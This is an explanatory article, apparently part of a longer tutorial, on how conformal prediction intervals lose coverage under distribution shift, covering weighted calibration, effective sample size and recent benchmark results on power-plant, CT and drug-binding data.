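If half the new hours are hard, the intervals cover 71% of outcomes, and a reader can't detect the change from their width. Separate margins for easy and hard hours would keep 90% coverage in every row, but they would also fail if errors within hot hours grew, for example because a turbine had worn. Under distribution shift, conformal inference therefore needs to be tested like the other methods and can't serve as the standard for testing them.

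### Adding a conformal step to five kinds of network

Kompa and colleagues found that raw ensembles lost the least coverage on distorted photographs, but they did not test conformal inference. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction…*, compared label sets with and without a conformal step for five methods: ordinary training, an ensemble of five networks, variational inference, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a sampling method) and a last-layer Laplace approximation.

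The raw sets add labels in order of probability, as in Kompa and colleagues' study, and the conformal sets use either one probability threshold or APS. In the first experiment, the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, calibrated on 1,000 undistorted test images, and tested on the other 9,000 and on distorted copies of them, with 19 kinds of distortion at five levels each. The table gives results on the calibration images at a nominal level of 95%.

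| Method | Coverage of raw sets | Labels per raw set | Labels per set with conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Sampling | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Laplace approximation | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 |

Scemama and Kapusta use these figures to explain how the conformal step affects coverage under shift. If a network is over-confident on the calibration data, the step enlarges its sets, which makes them more likely to contain the true label of an unfamiliar image. If the network is under-confident, the step shrinks its sets, which makes them less likely to contain that label. On strongly distorted photographs, removing about one label per set lowered coverage by roughly 20 percentage points for sampling and 10 for variational inference.

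The second experiment used CT images, each showing one of 11 organs. The researchers trained the networks on 13,000 images sliced from one direction (coronal), calibrated on 500 more, and tested on 8,829 sliced from another (sagittal). The nominal level is again 95%, and the number of labels per set is in brackets. This experiment left out the Laplace approximation.

| Method | Raw sets, calibration images | Raw sets, new direction | Conformal threshold, new direction | APS, new direction |
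|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 68% (2.2) | 70% (2.2) | 78% (3.6) |
| Ensemble | 96% | 77% (2.6) | 65% (1.6) | 80% (3.2) |
| Variational inference | 99% | 92% (4.8) | 66% (1.5) | 84% (3.3) |
| Sampling | 99% | 86% (3.1) | 65% (1.4) | 80% (2.6) |

The threshold lowered coverage by 26 points for variational inference and 22 for sampling, the two clearly under-confident methods. For the slightly over-confident ordinary network, it raised coverage by one point, much less than the variation of about five points between calibration sets. The gain was clearer at the 99% level, where coverage rose from 82% to 92%.

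The ensemble is an exception to the simple rule, because APS raised its coverage even though it was slightly under-confident. Set size on the calibration images is a better guide to coverage on the new direction than under-confidence is, because for all four methods the largest sets on the calibration images also had the highest coverage on the new direction.

The study's figures also suggest that most of the harm comes from the smaller sets rather than the conformal step itself. For sampling, conformal threshold sets at the 99% level covered 87% of the new images with 3.15 labels each, almost the same as the raw 95% sets (86% with 3.13 labels). Someone who expects shift could therefore keep the conformal step and choose a higher nominal level, but they couldn't determine from the calibration data how much higher it should be.

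### Weighting the calibration points

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired the rank argument for cases where only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose we have 100 calibration hours and one new hour, in no particular order. When hard hours rise from 10% to 50%, any given hard hour is nine times as likely to be the new one as any given easy hour. The repair gives each hour a weight in proportion to that probability:

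w(x) = frequency of input x in the new data / frequency of x in the calibration data

The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hard hour and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for an easy one. As in distance-weighted calibration, the margin is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, and the new hour's score is treated as infinite.

With 10 hard and 90 easy calibration hours and a new hard hour, the total weight is 105, and at most 10.5 of it can lie above the margin. The new hour accounts for 5. If the two largest errors both come from hard hours, the largest accounts for another 5, so the margin is the second-largest error, whereas the unweighted rule would use the tenth-largest.

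With unlimited data, the weighted margin approaches 3.85 megawatts and overall coverage returns to 90%. This is still only marginal coverage, an average of nearly 100% in easy hours and 80% in hard ones. Tibshirani and colleagues also note that coverage has no useful upper bound without further conditions on the weights. Weighted intervals may therefore be wider than 90% coverage requires, which makes them a less exact reference for comparing widths.

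### What must be known for the weights to work

The guarantee requires three things:

- Outcomes at a given input must have the same distribution as before.
- Every kind of input in the new data must have been possible in the calibration data.
- The weights must be known, at least up to a constant factor.

To estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, researchers train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). The weights are hard to estimate well when there are many input variables. But if only one simple quantity has changed, such as the share of hot hours, the ratio of its value in the new data to its value in the calibration data is enough.

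*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a bound by Lei and Candès for the case where the weights are wrong. Average coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in the weights over the calibration distribution. If an engineer expects 30% hard hours and gets 50%, coverage could fall by up to 20 percentage points under this bound. The actual loss in the example is much smaller, because the margin of 2.95 still covers 84%.

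Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled the rest to favour certain inputs. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without this shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. Weights from a random forest sometimes gave much longer intervals, and the researchers had to limit the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights.

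### The effective number of calibration points

In the same experiment, coverage varied more between splits after weighting, because a few heavily weighted points largely determined the margin. A common formula for the effective number of calibration points is

effective number = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 100 power-plant hours, the effective number of points is 36. Tibshirani and colleagues reran the unweighted method on data without shift, using only the effective number of points, and coverage varied by almost the same amount as with weighting.

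The formula can overstate the effective number of calibration points when the heavily weighted points also have the largest errors. In Pournaderi's example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but about 1% of the new data, so its weight is about 21. The formula reduces 1,000 calibration points only to about 830. At a nominal level of 95%, Pournaderi's bound for the coverage of a single calibration set is closer to what 190 points would give, because the group could account for a large part of the permitted misses. At the power plant, nearly all the misses are in the heavily weighted hours. By the same calculation, coverage with 100 hours varies about as much as it would with 21 ordinary ones.

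*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that weights estimated partly from the calibration inputs can give lower variance than the true weights. For example, if a calibration set happens to contain 15 hard hours instead of the expected ten, the true weights give hard hours too much influence, but estimated weights can correct for the excess.

Uneven weights can also make intervals infinite. As with distance weighting, an interval is finite only if the calibration points' total weight is at least nine times the new point's weight, so a hard hour with weight 5 needs about 45 calibration hours of the usual mix.

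### Recent tests under shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven datasets at a nominal coverage level of 95%. Under soft shift, some kinds of input became more common but still overlapped with the training data. Under hard shift, the new cases came from conditions that were rare or absent in training. For the power-plant data, this meant training on the coolest 75% of hours and testing on the hottest 25%. The table gives average coverage over the datasets for six methods, with interval width as a share of the outcome's range.

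| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout with predicted noise | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble with predicted noise | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Conformal, constant margin | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformalised Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

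The constant margin and CQR used boosted decision trees, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a conformal step on a network. Trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. On a building-heating dataset, CQR's trees predicted the same load for 40% glazing as for 25%, and its coverage there was 4%. A margin learned on data where the predictions were good can't correct for errors like these. The deep ensemble's interval widths still correlated with its errors under hard shift (median rank correlation 0.65), but the intervals were much too narrow.

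Lawal and colleagues also tested a weighted version of CQR. Under soft shift, it covered 95% of the outcomes for which it gave a finite interval. It gave infinite intervals for 54% of cases on a dataset with an effective number of 12, but for at most 1% where that number was above 120. Exact weights produced slightly more infinite intervals than estimated ones (28% against 26%), so the shortage of relevant points was the cause. Under hard shift, 85% of its intervals were infinite. For the hottest power-plant hours, 95% were infinite, which is reasonable when the calibration data contain no such hours.

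Weighting can't correct a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the same benchmark, an air-quality sensor was calibrated with different methods on data from before December 2004 and then used through the winter. Hardly any sensor readings were outside their earlier range, but the same readings now corresponded to different pollution levels. The ensemble's monthly coverage from December to March was between 77% and 84%.

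*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows that detecting a shift is a poor guide to how much coverage will fall. Lee trained boosted trees on eight supply-chain tasks, calibrated label sets for 90% coverage on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later months of the pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 on another. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the correlation between their results and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19.

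### The expert-routed method

Some conformal methods keep their coverage under shift without weighting. One is TESSERA, proposed by Badkul and Xie, whose October 2025 drug-binding study found that 90% dropout intervals covered 16% of true values. TESSERA passes each input to four small networks, called experts, and another network sets how much each expert's prediction counts. The conformal step divides the error by either the experts' disagreement or their predicted noise.

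The researchers split 350,400 protein–molecule pairs so that the test molecules had different scaffolds, or core structures, from the training molecules.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' disagreement, raw | 48% | 1.49 |
| Experts' predicted noise, raw | 40% | 1.07 |
| TESSERA, disagreement | 91% | 4.03 |
| TESSERA, predicted noise | 91% | 4.76 |
| Conformal, constant margin | 91% | 3.97 |

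The constant margin had the same coverage and slightly narrower intervals, so the experts can't be the reason that coverage held. The experts did rank predictions by likely error better than the constant margin did. Badkul and Xie acknowledge that theory doesn't guarantee coverage under this shift. One likely explanation for why coverage held is that a scaffold split normally puts each scaffold in only one part of the data. The calibration molecules would then also have been new to the network, and their errors would have been similar in size to the test errors.

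### What a tester should do

The most reliable response is to collect labelled cases from the new source, and a few are enough to detect a large failure. With 50 new hours, for example, coverage of 71% is more than four standard errors below 90%. Lawal and colleagues found that coverage loss closely followed the growth in prediction error, so a rise in errors on the first new labels is also a warning of lost coverage.

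If there are enough new cases, the tester should recalibrate on some and measure coverage on the rest. With 99 new calibration cases, coverage has a standard deviation of three percentage points, as before. Adding the new cases to the old ones works poorly. At the power plant, adding 100 new hours to 900 old ones would raise coverage only from 71% to 74%, because most of the calibration data would still describe the old mix. To keep the comparison fair, the tester should correct the intervals from ensembles and dropout networks with the same new cases.

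Without new labels, the tester can use weighting if there is good reason to believe that only the mix of inputs has changed. The report should then include the effective number of calibration points and the share of infinite intervals. For classifiers, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new, unlabelled images, using the network's guesses as labels. Treating every guess as correct would make the errors look too small, so their method partly randomises the labels when the network is uncertain. In tests on three image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

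If there are too few new cases to recalibrate, the tester should report coverage separately for each type and degree of shift, with the number of cases and the average interval width. Existing data can supply some of these results. For a power plant, the tester could train and calibrate on cooler hours and test on successively hotter bands. The tester should also test the raw methods without the conformal step, since that step may have lowered their coverage. The tester should keep these tests separate from the choice of settings, because Lawal and colleagues found that improvements from tuning on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.
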